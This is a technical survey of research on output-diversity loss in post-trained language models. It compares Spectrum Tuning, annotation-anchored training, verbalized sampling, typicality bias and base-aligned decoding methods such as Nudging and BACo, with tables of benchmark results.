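The training data also mattered. Models trained on standard test questions in the same layout gave 12.7 different valid answers from a description, compared with 21.8 for models trained on an equal amount of Spectrum Suite data. Starting from the aligned models' weights instead of the base models' gave 33.4 such answers, close to the usual 36.7. An aligned model can therefore regain broad coverage through further training, though this experiment did not test how well it could still chat.

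Human judges checked whether the results extended to open-ended requests, but only for Gemma. On NoveltyBench's curated prompts, the tuned model gave more distinct valid answers than the base or aligned version. On Infinity-Chat prompts, it did no better than a base model shown a few sample chats. Many of those prompts set conditions such as "in five words", which the tuned model often failed to meet.

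Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether the models matched known proportions, such as a country's answers to a survey question or the odds of drawing each colour from an urn. They measured the match with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The average was 0.069 for the tuned models, 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the aligned ones. Tuning significantly improved the match over the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons and worsened it in one.

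These figures make the base models look better than they are, because the calculation includes only valid answers and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The base models put only about half their probability on valid answers, while the tuned models put more than 90% on them.

### A narrow default and a lost alternative

Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of cultural disagreements and measured two effects separately. The first, default collapse, is the narrowing of answers to neutral prompts. The second is the loss of in-context steerability, the ability to take another view on request. Their questions pose everyday choices, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. A question counts as steerable only if the model picks the matching option whichever side it is told to take.

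After three epochs of supervised fine-tuning towards one side, Llama-3.1 chose that side on every neutral question. The share of steerable questions fell from 88% to 0.9%.

DPO on GPT-4.1 mini showed that the two losses can occur separately. The default collapsed almost completely at every penalty weight, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. With a strong enough penalty, a developer can give a model a firm default while keeping it steerable toward the alternative.

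Disagreement among raters did little to make the models' default answers more varied unless the raters were almost evenly split. Dierking and colleagues trained reward models on simulated preferences and then ran RLHF with a very weak KL penalty. The models chose the majority's side on 92% of neutral questions when the preferences were unanimous, 93% when they were split 75 to 25, and 70% when they were split 55 to 45.

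Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the loss of steerability, because models that almost never picked the requested option could still argue for it. The researchers also asked the Llama models to argue for the untrained side in their own words, and a judging model rated the replies from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully takes the requested side. The average fell only from 6.28 to 5.12.

Training the collapsed Llama models to recognize which option matches which view brought steerability back to 95%, with the default still at 90%. In a second experiment, on political survey questions, SFT towards one group's views lowered Llama's steerability from 46% to 31%, even though the share of questions on which it recognized both sides rose from 13% to 33%. Poor recognition therefore can't be the whole cause of the lost steerability.

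Sorensen and colleagues found signs of the same loss in released models, which they steered with examples as well as descriptions. In 76 comparisons on tasks that require adapting to new information, the aligned version was significantly less accurate than the base version in 35 and more accurate in only 7. Alignment did little harm on ordinary knowledge and reasoning tests, where examples only draw out what the model has already learned.

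In a test using the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, models saw some of a person's answers and predicted the next one. Three versions of Gemma were about equally accurate, at 42.6% after Spectrum Tuning, 42.1% for the base model and 40.4% for the aligned one. But their average losses were 1.36, 1.50 and 4.10, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 26%, 22% and 2% for the person's actual answer. The aligned model's loss was much higher because it gave very little probability to answers other than its top guess.

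Spectrum Tuning had a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons across the multiple-choice tests. Its accuracy was usually about the same, so it improved the models' confidence estimates more than their predictions about people.

### Chat quality after Spectrum Tuning

Spectrum Tuning does not produce a chat assistant and mostly leaves a base model's chat ability unchanged. The tuned Gemma won 5.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and scored 41% on the instruction-following test IFEval, while the aligned version won 53.8% and scored 81%. Tuned Qwen did better, with 30.4% on AlpacaEval and 71% on IFEval, but its base model already had 33.5% and 73%.

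The tuned models also try to follow any description, so a developer would have to train them further to refuse harmful requests. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that good single replies and broad coverage may conflict enough to require separate models.

The method's data are also harder to collect than ordinary instruction data. Each task requires many interchangeable answers, and modelling individuals requires several answers from the same person. Existing surveys and rating datasets supply these for opinions and short texts, but few chatbot requests come with dozens of independent human replies.

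### Sampling a label before the answer

Another approach uses ordinary instruction data but keeps its narrow range of subjects from limiting what the model writes about. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) call this annotation-anchored training in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They first studied released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models and found that stories became more varied with model size in base models but less varied in aligned models. In their own training runs, stories became less varied as models fitted the instruction data better, and adding more examples of the same kind reduced variety further.

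The method splits writing into choosing what a text is about and putting it into words. If z stands for the content and x for the prompt, the probability of an answer y is

π(y) = Σ R(z given x) × Q(y given x and z)

where the sum runs over all possible contents. R is the probability of choosing a content, and Q is the probability of writing the answer once the content is fixed. Instruction data should improve Q, but ordinary SFT narrows R as well.

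To separate the two, Springer and colleagues use a labelling model to write short labels for the content of every passage in the pretraining text. For example, a passage from a novel in which Mrs. Sinclair leaves for the city gets labels for its topic (family relationships), its action (departure) and the people named. They then pretrain a new model on the passages, with each passage's labels placed in front of it. The model learns which labels are likely to come next and how to write a passage that fits them.

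Each SFT example consists of a prompt, labels for the reply, and the reply. The loss leaves out the labels, so the model learns to write good replies from given labels without learning which labels are common in the instruction data. In 0.3% of examples, the loss also includes the names of the label types, such as "location", to keep the format stable.

The paper gives example responses to a request for a story that begins with "Once upon a time". A model with ordinary SFT wrote about a young girl named Alice with a heart as vast as the ocean. A model with annotation-anchored training first sampled the labels "location: Baghdad" and "entity: Mir Hussein", then continued from them with a story about a woman called Amira who is drawn to a shadowy figure, in which Mir Hussein appears by name. On another draw, it sampled "world-building" and "global issues" and described a world of soaring crime.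 The software removes the labels before anyone reads the story.

These labels describe the content from the start, unlike MoDA's role numbers. They help only if they describe a choice that the prompt leaves open. Springer and colleagues suggest labelling the proof strategy for a mathematics problem, but have not tested this.

### How much variety the labels preserve

Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters and then applied SFT with the Tülu 3 data. A judging model labeled each story with one word for each of eight attributes, including genre, location and main character. The diversity score is the entropy of those words, averaged over the attributes.

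| Model | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, ordinary pretraining | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Base, pretraining with labels | 8.51 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Annotation-anchored, no labels sampled | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The method closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the ordinary base model at the largest size, 2.5B, and 73% and 56% at the smaller sizes. After SFT, the 2.5B model's stories were as varied as those of its own base model. The smaller models lost variety, probably because changing the weights to improve replies also changes how the model picks labels, even when the loss ignores the labels.

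The last row shows that the variety depends on sampling a label. When the same models answered without labels, their stories varied about as little as after ordinary SFT. Adding labels only during SFT didn't help much either.

The annotation-anchored models also gave more varied replies to chat prompts from NoveltyBench, WildChat and Infinity-Chat, as measured by embedding distance. On stories, they were more diverse than ordinary SFT at the same judged quality across a range of temperatures. One Qwen model wrote the labels and judged both diversity and quality, so its biases could have affected the results. Springer and colleagues repeated the diversity test at the largest size with GPT-5.4 as the judge. At a temperature of 1, annotation-anchored training still scored higher, 8.10 to 7.39, but the gap was half as wide as with the Qwen judge.

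Annotation-anchored training also made narrow fine-tuning data less harmful. The researchers trained 2.5B models on about 200,000 synthetic stories restricted to 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in new stories followed the variety in the data. With annotation-anchored training, it depended much less on the data, and restricting the narrators' personalities instead of the topics had almost no effect.

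### What labelled training costs

General ability held up well, though perhaps not quite as well as the averages suggest. Over nine knowledge and reasoning tests, the 2.5B models averaged 62.3% with annotation-anchored training and 62.4% with ordinary SFT. The annotation-anchored model scored more than 8 points higher on BoolQ but averaged 1.2 points lower on the other eight tests. A small loss would be unsurprising, because the labels took up part of a fixed pretraining budget and left less of it for text. On GSM8K, the annotation-anchored model scored 36.4% and the SFT model 35.4%.

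The experiments did not include IFEval or AlpacaEval, so they give less evidence about instruction following and chat than about knowledge. They also stopped after SFT. Later preference training could narrow the choice of subject again if it rewarded labels along with replies, because it would favour the labels that lead to high-scoring replies.

The largest drawback is that the method has to start in pretraining, so developers cannot apply it to a finished base model. Labelling the pretraining text took about three days on eight H100 processors, while pretraining the 2.5B model on the same machine took two. Developers can reuse the labels for models of any size, but larger models usually need more text, which also needs labels.

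## Asking the model for a distribution of answers

Most of the methods so far require training a model, but a user can also get more varied answers by changing the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking the model for several answers in one reply, each with a probability.

A prompt might read, "Write five metaphors for time, and give the probability that you would answer with each one." Suppose the reply lists a river (0.40), a thief (0.25), an ocean (0.15), a tailor (0.12) and a candle (0.08). Software then picks one at random according to these probabilities and shows it to the user. Each request generates a new list. If every list looked like this one, users would see the river 40% of the time, while with direct prompting they might see it nearly every time.

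A user who wants many answers can keep the whole list, as Zhang and colleagues did in most of their experiments. To collect 30 poems for a prompt, they made six calls for five poems each and kept them all, so the stated probabilities did not affect which poems were included.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant in which the model reasons step by step before writing the list, and another in which the user asks for five more answers in the same conversation, so the model can see what it has already written. The prompt can also ask only for answers whose probability is below a threshold, such as 0.05. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, diversity generally rose as the threshold was lowered towards 0.001, so a user can control diversity without changing the temperature.

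### Raters' preference for typical text

Zhang and colleagues trace much of the diversity loss to the people who compare answers. Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to process. If raters lean towards the more familiar of two equally good answers, the reward model learns to do the same. This is typicality bias. The paper measures how typical an answer is by its log probability under the base model, which also serves as the reference model in the derivation:

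r(y) = r_true(y) + λ × log π_ref(y)

Here r_true(y) is the answer's real quality and λ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the RLHF optimum gives

π(y) = π_ref(y)^(1 + λ/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β) / Z

The bias therefore increases the ratio between the probabilities of equally good answers. If λ is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. If the reference model writes a river metaphor twice as often as an equally good thief metaphor, the river metaphor then becomes 2^6.7, or about 104, times as likely as the thief metaphor.

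The value 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the reply with the higher probability under a base model also tended to be rated more helpful. It did, with an estimated λ of 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. The preference is moderate, since a reply one standard deviation more typical than the other is rated more helpful a little under 60% of the time.

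But these estimates can't be put directly into the formula, because the HelpSteer test used the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for answers of n tokens is 1 + λ/(nβ). For answers of 100 tokens at β = 0.1, the exponent is only 1.06, and a ratio of 2 to 1 grows to 2.1 to 1. At β = 0.001, the exponent is 6.7 again. The bias could therefore be a major or minor cause of collapse, depending on answer length and the weight of the KL penalty.

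Two replies with the same correctness rating can also differ in quality. A clear, well-organized reply may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case raters who prefer it aren't biased. In four other preference datasets, the preferred reply was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time. That comparison didn't control for correctness, and in one of the datasets the ratings came from GPT-4 instead of people.

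### Why a list can contain what single answers lack

According to Zhang and colleagues, a collapsed model's most likely reply still depends on the kind of request. Its most likely reply to a request for one joke is a single joke, but for a request for five, it is a list of five different jokes. The model writes each item with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate calls.

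Picking at random from a plain list gives every item the same probability, however common or rare it would be in ordinary text. A list with probabilities can record that some answers are more common than others. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a list can reproduce the base model's distribution exactly if it contains every possible answer with the right probability. The proof doesn't show that a model will write such a list. A list of five jokes contains only a tiny part of all possible jokes, so variety between calls still depends on the model writing different lists.

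A question with a short list of possible answers allows a fairer test of the idea. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 to list every US state with its probability, then compared those probabilities with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a large collection of web text. The KL divergence from the RedPajama frequencies was 0.12 for Claude and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.44 for a plain list that treats all states alike. RedPajama is only a stand-in for the companies' own training data. A version of *Verbalized Sampling* at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 gives a simpler explanation, that asking for a distribution relieves the pressure to give one typical answer.

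### Diversity and quality in creative writing

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, using models that included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the paper's results averaged over the nine or ten models in each task. Diversity is the mean embedding distance as a percentage, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality. "List" means asking for five answers without probabilities, and "verbalized" means the plain version of verbalized sampling.

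| Task | Diversity: direct | List | Verbalized | Quality: direct | List | Verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories | 22.3 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 59.7 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 82.8 |

Verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting. Quality fell by about one point for poems and jokes, and by three points for stories.

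In the paper's examples, direct prompting for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" repeatedly produced stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves a man called Liam beside a cold bed. Verbalized sampling produced stories about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables. Direct prompting for a joke about cars produced the same one, about a fork in the road, all five times.

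On poems, the variants that added step-by-step reasoning or several turns scored higher than direct prompting on both diversity and quality. Diversity averaged 25.8 and quality 64.7 with reasoning, compared with 23.2 and 66.4 with several turns. Part of the quality gain comes from reasoning itself, which also raised quality to 63.4 when the model wrote only one poem per call. Diversity was only 12.2 in that case, so the variety came from asking for several poems.

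The gains also held at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, verbalized sampling traded off quality and diversity better than direct or list prompting, and raising the temperature increased diversity further.

Zhang and colleagues also measured poem diversity after each stage of Tülu 3's training. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 45.4%. With direct prompting, the score dropped to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, while with verbalized sampling it stayed at about 30% throughout. They report that this retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Direct prompting retained 23.8% after DPO, so verbalized sampling recovered a little over half of what direct prompting had lost.

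These results also limit what typicality bias can explain. About 70% of the fall in diversity under direct prompting came during SFT, before the model was trained on comparisons between answers. The SFT examples may be typical too, but that is a different cause from the raters' preferences that the paper models. A prompt can help whatever the cause, so the method's success doesn't confirm that typicality bias is the explanation.

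### Accuracy and safety

A method that produces unusual answers might also produce false or harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues tested accuracy by asking nine models 300 factual questions from SimpleQA. With verbalized sampling, the answer with the highest stated probability was correct 32.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% for direct prompting. At least one of five answers was correct for 44.8% of questions with verbalized sampling and 43.0% with direct prompting. Results varied by model. For Qwen3-235B, this second measure was lower with verbalized sampling (49.8%) than with direct prompting (60.3%).

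This check scored only the top answer, so it doesn't cover drawing an answer at random from the list. When a question has one correct answer, the other four answers in the list are usually wrong, and drawing according to the stated probabilities would show some of them to users. The method therefore suits questions with many good answers.

The safety check tested six models on 353 harmful requests. The models refused 98.2% of them with direct prompting, 97.2% with list prompting and 97.5% with verbalized sampling. These differences are smaller than the spread the paper reports for each method. The published results cover the plain, reasoning and multi-turn versions of verbalized sampling, but not prompts that ask only for low-probability answers, which would be more worrying.

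### How much the probabilities add

Verbalized sampling asks the model for several answers and their probabilities. List prompting, which asks only for the answers, produced about two-thirds of the total gain in embedding distance for poems, three-fifths for stories and 85% for jokes. On 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, direct prompting covered 10% of the correct answers in 100 tries. List prompting covered 64%, and adding probabilities raised this to 67%.

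Human ratings are less uniform. People rated pairs of texts from the same method on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct | List | Verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The list produced almost all of the gain for jokes but almost none for stories, where the probabilities seem to have produced most of it. Each average is based on only 30 pairs from ten topics, written by a single model, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance.

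Zhang and colleagues also simulated conversations in which one person asks another to donate to a children's charity. At each turn the model wrote several possible replies and the software chose one. They measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations. The gap was 0.39 with direct prompting, 0.29 with a list and 0.25 when the software drew replies by their stated probabilities. It was smallest, 0.20, when the model wrote probabilities but the software chose at random. That version also let the model decide how many replies to write, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing at random. It does show that having the model write probabilities can help even if the software ignores them. No method much changed the error for individual conversations.

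Asking for probabilities gave no consistent advantage in a later test. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers per prompt and added up the quality scores of the distinct ones, as a share of the highest possible total. Their standard prompt asked the model to list every answer it could think of. Adding a request for each answer's probability, either in the prompt or in a standing instruction to the model, gave similar or worse results.

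Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement, since Zhang and colleagues mostly used embedding distance and Liu and colleagues counted distinct answers. Liu and colleagues also let the model choose the length of the list, while Zhang and colleagues usually asked for five answers. Both groups found that several answers from one call are more diverse than the same number from separate calls. A user who finds the probabilities awkward to handle will usually lose little by leaving them out.

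### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model may describe a distribution accurately even though its separate answers don't follow it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls at temperature 1, it answered A every time. When they swapped the two percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction affected only which single answer the model gave.

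GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model gave 37 in 52% of calls. Other model families most often gave different numbers, such as 73 and 47.

Raising the temperature can't fix this. In some of the tests, the top answer's score was more than 14 above the next one's. Turning that gap into a 70 to 30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

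Jang and colleagues measured the error as the share of probability that would have to move between answers to match the target. They tried eight prompts that asked for one draw per call, including some that warned the model about its bias, gave examples or walked it through a sampling algorithm. With these prompts, the average error over five tasks was between 0.43 and 0.52. Two other prompts asked the model to describe the distribution in a single call, one as probabilities and the other as a list of example draws, and both reduced the error to 0.03.

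The plain list of examples did so well because it could repeat answers. Seven As and three Bs express a 70 to 30 split as clearly as two percentages do. Zhang and colleagues assume that every item in a list is different when they prove that lists can only represent equal probabilities. That assumption suits a request for five jokes but not a request for ten draws from a distribution.

In these tasks, the prompt had already stated the target distribution or made it obvious. Jang and colleagues tested a harder case, public opinion. They took 100 survey questions from the Pew Research Center and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people, described by age, race, sex, education, income and party. The error against real survey results was 0.46, compared with 0.22 for a single call that asked for the population's distribution of answers without describing any individuals. The simulated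 people's answers varied too little. In 57% of the combinations of person and question that were retested, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls. Researchers who need a separate answer from each simulated person can shuffle the answer options and reword the question between calls, which cut the error by 21%.

Post-training makes the models worse at sampling. Across five tasks, the average error rose from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B's base model to 0.34 in the aligned version, and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5 7B. In OLMo 2, it rose after each stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 at the end. Further pretraining on code barely changed Qwen's error, so more training alone doesn't cause the problem. But the base models didn't sample reliably either, and all of them failed when there were five options with unequal probabilities.

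When there are few possible answers, verbalized sampling only requires the model to write them down with their probabilities, and an ordinary random number generator picks one. This avoids relying on the model's own sampling, which tends to collapse onto the same answers. With open-ended text, the model still uses that sampling to choose which five answers to list, so an answer it puts on every list, such as a river, will keep turning up.

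### What a stated probability means

If a model states a probability of 0.15 for a joke, that number can at most express how typical the joke is compared with other possible ones. It can't be the probability that the model would write that exact joke, which is far lower. If the model gives each token of a 30-token joke a probability of 50%, the whole joke has a probability of about one in a billion.

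Zhang and colleagues tried seven definitions of the number, including a probability, a percentage, a confidence score and perplexity, which is lower for more likely text. All of them made poems more diverse, and none was clearly best across models and tasks. Since even perplexity worked, despite its reversed scale, the request may help mainly by prompting the model to consider less typical answers, not because the numbers are accurate.

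The numbers do carry some information in another kind of task. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, had models estimate how likely a statement was, then read one new sentence that made it more or less likely, and estimate again. In one condition the models gave five estimates with weights that added up to one. In 14 of the 15 set-ups, including one with GPT-6.1, the estimate with the largest weight responded most strongly in the right direction, and the weighted average responded more strongly than the plain average. In a smaller test with two OpenAI models, leaving out the weights halved the spread of the five estimates, which gives some support to the idea that asking for numbers makes a list more varied. However, the models were estimating probabilities, not writing stories or jokes. Jhang also cites research in which models' confidence in several candidate answers often added up to more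 than 100%, so software has to rescale the numbers before using them to pick an answer at random.

A model's stated distribution can be stable without being right. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, described a traveller to nine open models and asked for the probability of each of 300 US airports being the destination. Repeated calls to the same model soon settled on the same leading airports. But Llama models ranging from 8 to 405 billion parameters had the same top five in fewer than 13% of cases. Their distributions differed more from one another than any one model's did when the researchers changed the traveller's description. At most one of these distributions can be close to the truth, and their stability doesn't show which. A user who samples answers by stated probability therefore relies on one model's guess about what is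 typical.

### Tokens, long lists and small models

Drawing one answer from a list of five takes about five times as many output tokens as asking for one answer, because the software throws the other four away. This hardly matters for a joke, but it makes a long report slow and expensive. A user who keeps all five answers uses few extra tokens per answer. Zhang and colleagues compared methods at the same total number of answers, so their results apply most directly to users who keep all the answers.

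Longer lists of answers are more diverse but lower in quality. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of poems per call from 1 to 20, diversity rose and quality fell, though verbalized sampling balanced the two better than a plain list did. Liu and colleagues measured the trade-off on real user requests, with a model picked at random from 18 open ones for each request. Asking for one answer at a time gave 13.7 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10. Asking for all possible answers gave 27.8 distinct ones, but quality fell to 3.7. Within a list, later answers were worse than earlier ones. On a second set of prompts, the answers also became about two-thirds shorter. Long lists may therefore be useful for story ideas but not for full stories.

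When asked for every answer they could think of, the newer commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an average of about seven per call. This was well short of a complete list, so collecting 50 answers still took several calls.

Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling raised diversity 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger models as in smaller ones. They found this on poems, comparing GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With plain verbalized sampling, the difference is due entirely to the Gemini models. Flash gained 6.2 points and Pro 14.8, while GPT-4.1 mini gained 6.4 and GPT-4.1 only 4.6. On stories, the smaller models gained slightly more than the larger ones.

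The evidence that small models lose more quality is somewhat better. On stories, quality fell by 6.7 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 5.2 for GPT-4.1 and 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and didn't fall for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Writing five good answers in a fixed format, with a number for each, is harder than writing one. Size isn't the only factor, since Llama 3.1 70B lost 7.2 points on poems.

No prompt can bring out an answer that the model has almost entirely lost. Karouzos and colleagues argue from their Olmo 3 results that changes at inference alone cannot fix this loss, and *PRISM* (2026) uses that point to argue for training models to be diverse on demand. Prompting can also work together with changes to the model itself, as *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) found when it combined verbalized sampling with layers restored from the base model.

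## Combining the base model with the aligned model

Prompting can only draw on the variety that an aligned model still has, and the base model has much more. In Wang and colleagues' test of Llama-3-8B, the base model averaged 8.13 distinct answers out of ten with a reward of 1.28, while the aligned model averaged 2.58 distinct answers with a reward of 7.62. Several methods try to combine the base model's variety with the aligned model's quality, either by running the two models side by side or by building one model from parts of both.

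### Three ways to mix while decoding

The simplest way to combine the models is to pool their answers, drawing five of the ten from each. Pooling doesn't improve any single answer. With the two Llama models, the average reward would be 4.45, and a user shown one answer at random would get a base-model answer half the time.

Software can also average the two models' probabilities for each token and sample from the result. Suppose the aligned model continues "Time is a" with "river" 98% of the time, and the base model does so 20% of the time. The average is 59%, which leaves 41% for other continuations. But averaging applies to every token, including those where variety doesn't help. If the base model gives 2% of its probability at each token to words that would derail the answer, and the aligned model gives them none, the average gives them 1%. An answer of 100 tokens would then contain at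 least one such word about 63% of the time.

A third option is to pick one of the two models for each token, so that the base model writes only where its variety is useful. This is practical because the models agree on most tokens. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, had aligned models answer questions and checked how highly the base model ranked each token. The models disagreed mostly where the base model was unsure. With Llama-2-70B on math problems, the base model gave its top token a probability below 50% at only 11% of positions, but these positions included more than 80% of the clear disagreements.

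Nudging lets the base model write and brings in an aligned model for one word whenever the probability of the base model's top token falls below a threshold, usually 30% or 40%. In one example, 43 children try out for a basketball team, 26 get called back, and the question is how many didn't make the cut. The base model alone immediately answers 21. With Nudging, the aligned model supplies a few words such as "Sure" and "So, let's", and the base model works through the steps and reaches the correct answer, 17.

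The aligned model can be much smaller than the base model. Adding a 7-billion-parameter aligned model raised Llama-2-70B's average score on eleven tests from 33.8% to 57.9%, slightly above the 56.7% scored by its own aligned version. In a smaller comparison, Nudging scored 58.0%, while averaging the two models' probabilities scored 48.0% and took more than ten times as long.

Fei and colleagues wanted better answers from base models. They always took the most likely token, so they did not measure variety. Feng, Yu and colleagues also aimed at quality in *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (2025). They used an extra model to decide whether the pretrained or the aligned model should write the next segment of a reply. Across 18 datasets, this method beat other ways of combining models by an average of 12.9%.

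### How BACo chooses a model for each token

Wang and colleagues designed Base-Aligned Model Collaboration (BACo) to improve diversity and quality together. Like Nudging, BACo can choose between the two models based on how unsure the base model is, but it makes the opposite choice. When the base model is unsure, Nudging turns to the aligned model, while BACo uses the base model, on the grounds that several continuations are plausible at that point.

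A base model's uncertainty can also be less useful when it comes from not having learned how an assistant formats a reply. BACo therefore adds rules based on content. One rule assigns punctuation and formatting, such as line breaks, to the aligned model, and another assigns it function words, such as "and" and "if".

The best version combines the punctuation rule with the confidence rule and works as follows:

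1. The aligned model writes the first token, because early tokens have a large effect on the rest of the answer.
2. After each complete word, the software computes both models' probabilities for the next token.
3. If the next token would be punctuation or formatting, the aligned model writes it.
4. Otherwise, the base model writes the next word if the probability of its top token is below a threshold, γ. If not, the aligned model writes it.
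5. The answer can end only when the end marker is the aligned model's most likely next token.

An appendix to the paper words the combined rule differently. Taken literally, that wording would send almost every word to the base model at any threshold, so the steps here follow the main text.

The table shows made-up probabilities for the sentence "One reputed job is a teacher.", written in reply to "Name one reputed job." Here γ is 0.3.

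| Next token | Probability of the base model's top token | Model that writes it |
|---|---|---|
| One | not used | Aligned (first token) |
| reputed | 80% | Aligned |
| job | 95% | Aligned |
| is | 75% | Aligned |
| a | 45% | Aligned |
| teacher | 12% | Base |
| . | not used | Aligned (punctuation) |

The base model writes only one word, which determines the answer. If it had begun a word that takes several tokens, such as "anesthetist", it would have finished the word before the software applied the rules again. Otherwise the aligned model might have to complete a fragment of a word that it would split into tokens differently.

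With a larger γ, the base model generates more of the words. With γ at 0.5, the base model would also generate the word after "is" and might begin a different kind of sentence. With γ at 0.1, the aligned model would generate every word, including the name of the job. A user can adjust γ much like a temperature, without changing either model.

In the replies the paper prints for this prompt, the aligned model named data scientist seven times out of ten and pilot the other three. BACo's replies included a doctor, a teacher, a policeman, a secretary, an art conservator and a cook in a Michelin-starred restaurant. But one BACo reply followed "One reputed job is" with "Click here for more information".

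### Coverage and dominance

Varying γ traces a curve of quality against diversity. To compare these curves, Wang and colleagues paired each of two quality measures with each of eleven diversity measures, which gave 22 graphs. They summarized each graph with two scores and averaged the results.

Coverage is the area under a method's curve of diversity against quality, after both scores are rescaled. A quality of 0 is the base model's score at temperature 1, and a quality of 1 is the aligned model's score. For diversity, 0 is the aligned model's score and 1 is the highest possible score. Suppose a method reaches a diversity of 0.8 at quality 0, 0.6 at quality 0.5 and 0.1 at quality 1. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.35 + 0.175, or 0.525. The calculation ignores points outside the 0 to 1 range on either axis, such as answers worse than the base model's.

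Dominance measures how often a method offers the best trade-off between quality and diversity. The researchers plot all the methods' points on one graph and keep only those that no other point beats on both measures. These points form a frontier, and they assign each point the stretch of it that lies closest. They then calculate each method's share of the frontier along each axis. A method's dominance is the harmonic mean of its two shares.

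Coverage favours methods with a wide range of useful settings. Dominance depends on which other methods are compared, because two similar methods split the frontier between them. It also disadvantages methods with a single setting, since one point can hold only a small part of the frontier.

The table gives averages over three datasets: short requests from NoveltyBench, real conversations from WildChat, and long stories from Narrative-Discourse. The rows for single models come from varying their temperature.

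| Method | Coverage, wording | Coverage, meaning | Coverage, overall | Dominance, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 14.3% |
| Aligned model | 0.269 | 0.104 | 0.186 | 39.0% |
| Nudging | 0.276 | 0.247 | 0.261 | 9.6% |
| BACo | 0.445 | 0.360 | 0.403 | 32.7% |

BACo has the highest coverage, but the aligned model holds a larger share of the frontier. Wang and colleagues attribute this to very high temperatures, which produce long, low-quality texts with many different words. On measures of meaning alone, BACo held 40.5% of the frontier and the aligned model 29.2%. The best method that pooled answers or averaged probabilities held only 1.5%, and on NoveltyBench averaging held none.

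BACo's advantage over Nudging varied by task. On NoveltyBench, BACo's coverage was 0.474 to Nudging's 0.176, but the gap was much smaller on WildChat, 0.463 to 0.408. On long stories, Nudging had slightly higher coverage for meaning, 0.194 to 0.174. When the researchers repeated the NoveltyBench test with Olmo 2 models, Nudging also had higher overall coverage, 0.281 to 0.236, though BACo's dominance was far higher, 44.0% to 5.5%.

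BACo also gave more diverse answers than the aligned model at the same accuracy on GSM8K's math problems. In a test based on Artificial Hivemind, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers set γ so that BACo matched the quality of min-p sampling. With BACo, 15% of answer pairs had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p, so most answers to the same prompt were still fairly alike.

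### Random switching and pairs of aligned models

The choice of rule has a fairly small effect on coverage. When Wang and colleagues picked the base model at random with probability γ, coverage on NoveltyBench was 0.451, compared with 0.474 for the best rule.

| Rule | Coverage, wording | Coverage, meaning | Dominance, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.493 | 0.409 | 17.0% |
| Confidence only | 0.433 | 0.397 | 8.5% |
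| Function words only | 0.419 | 0.382 | 4.7% |
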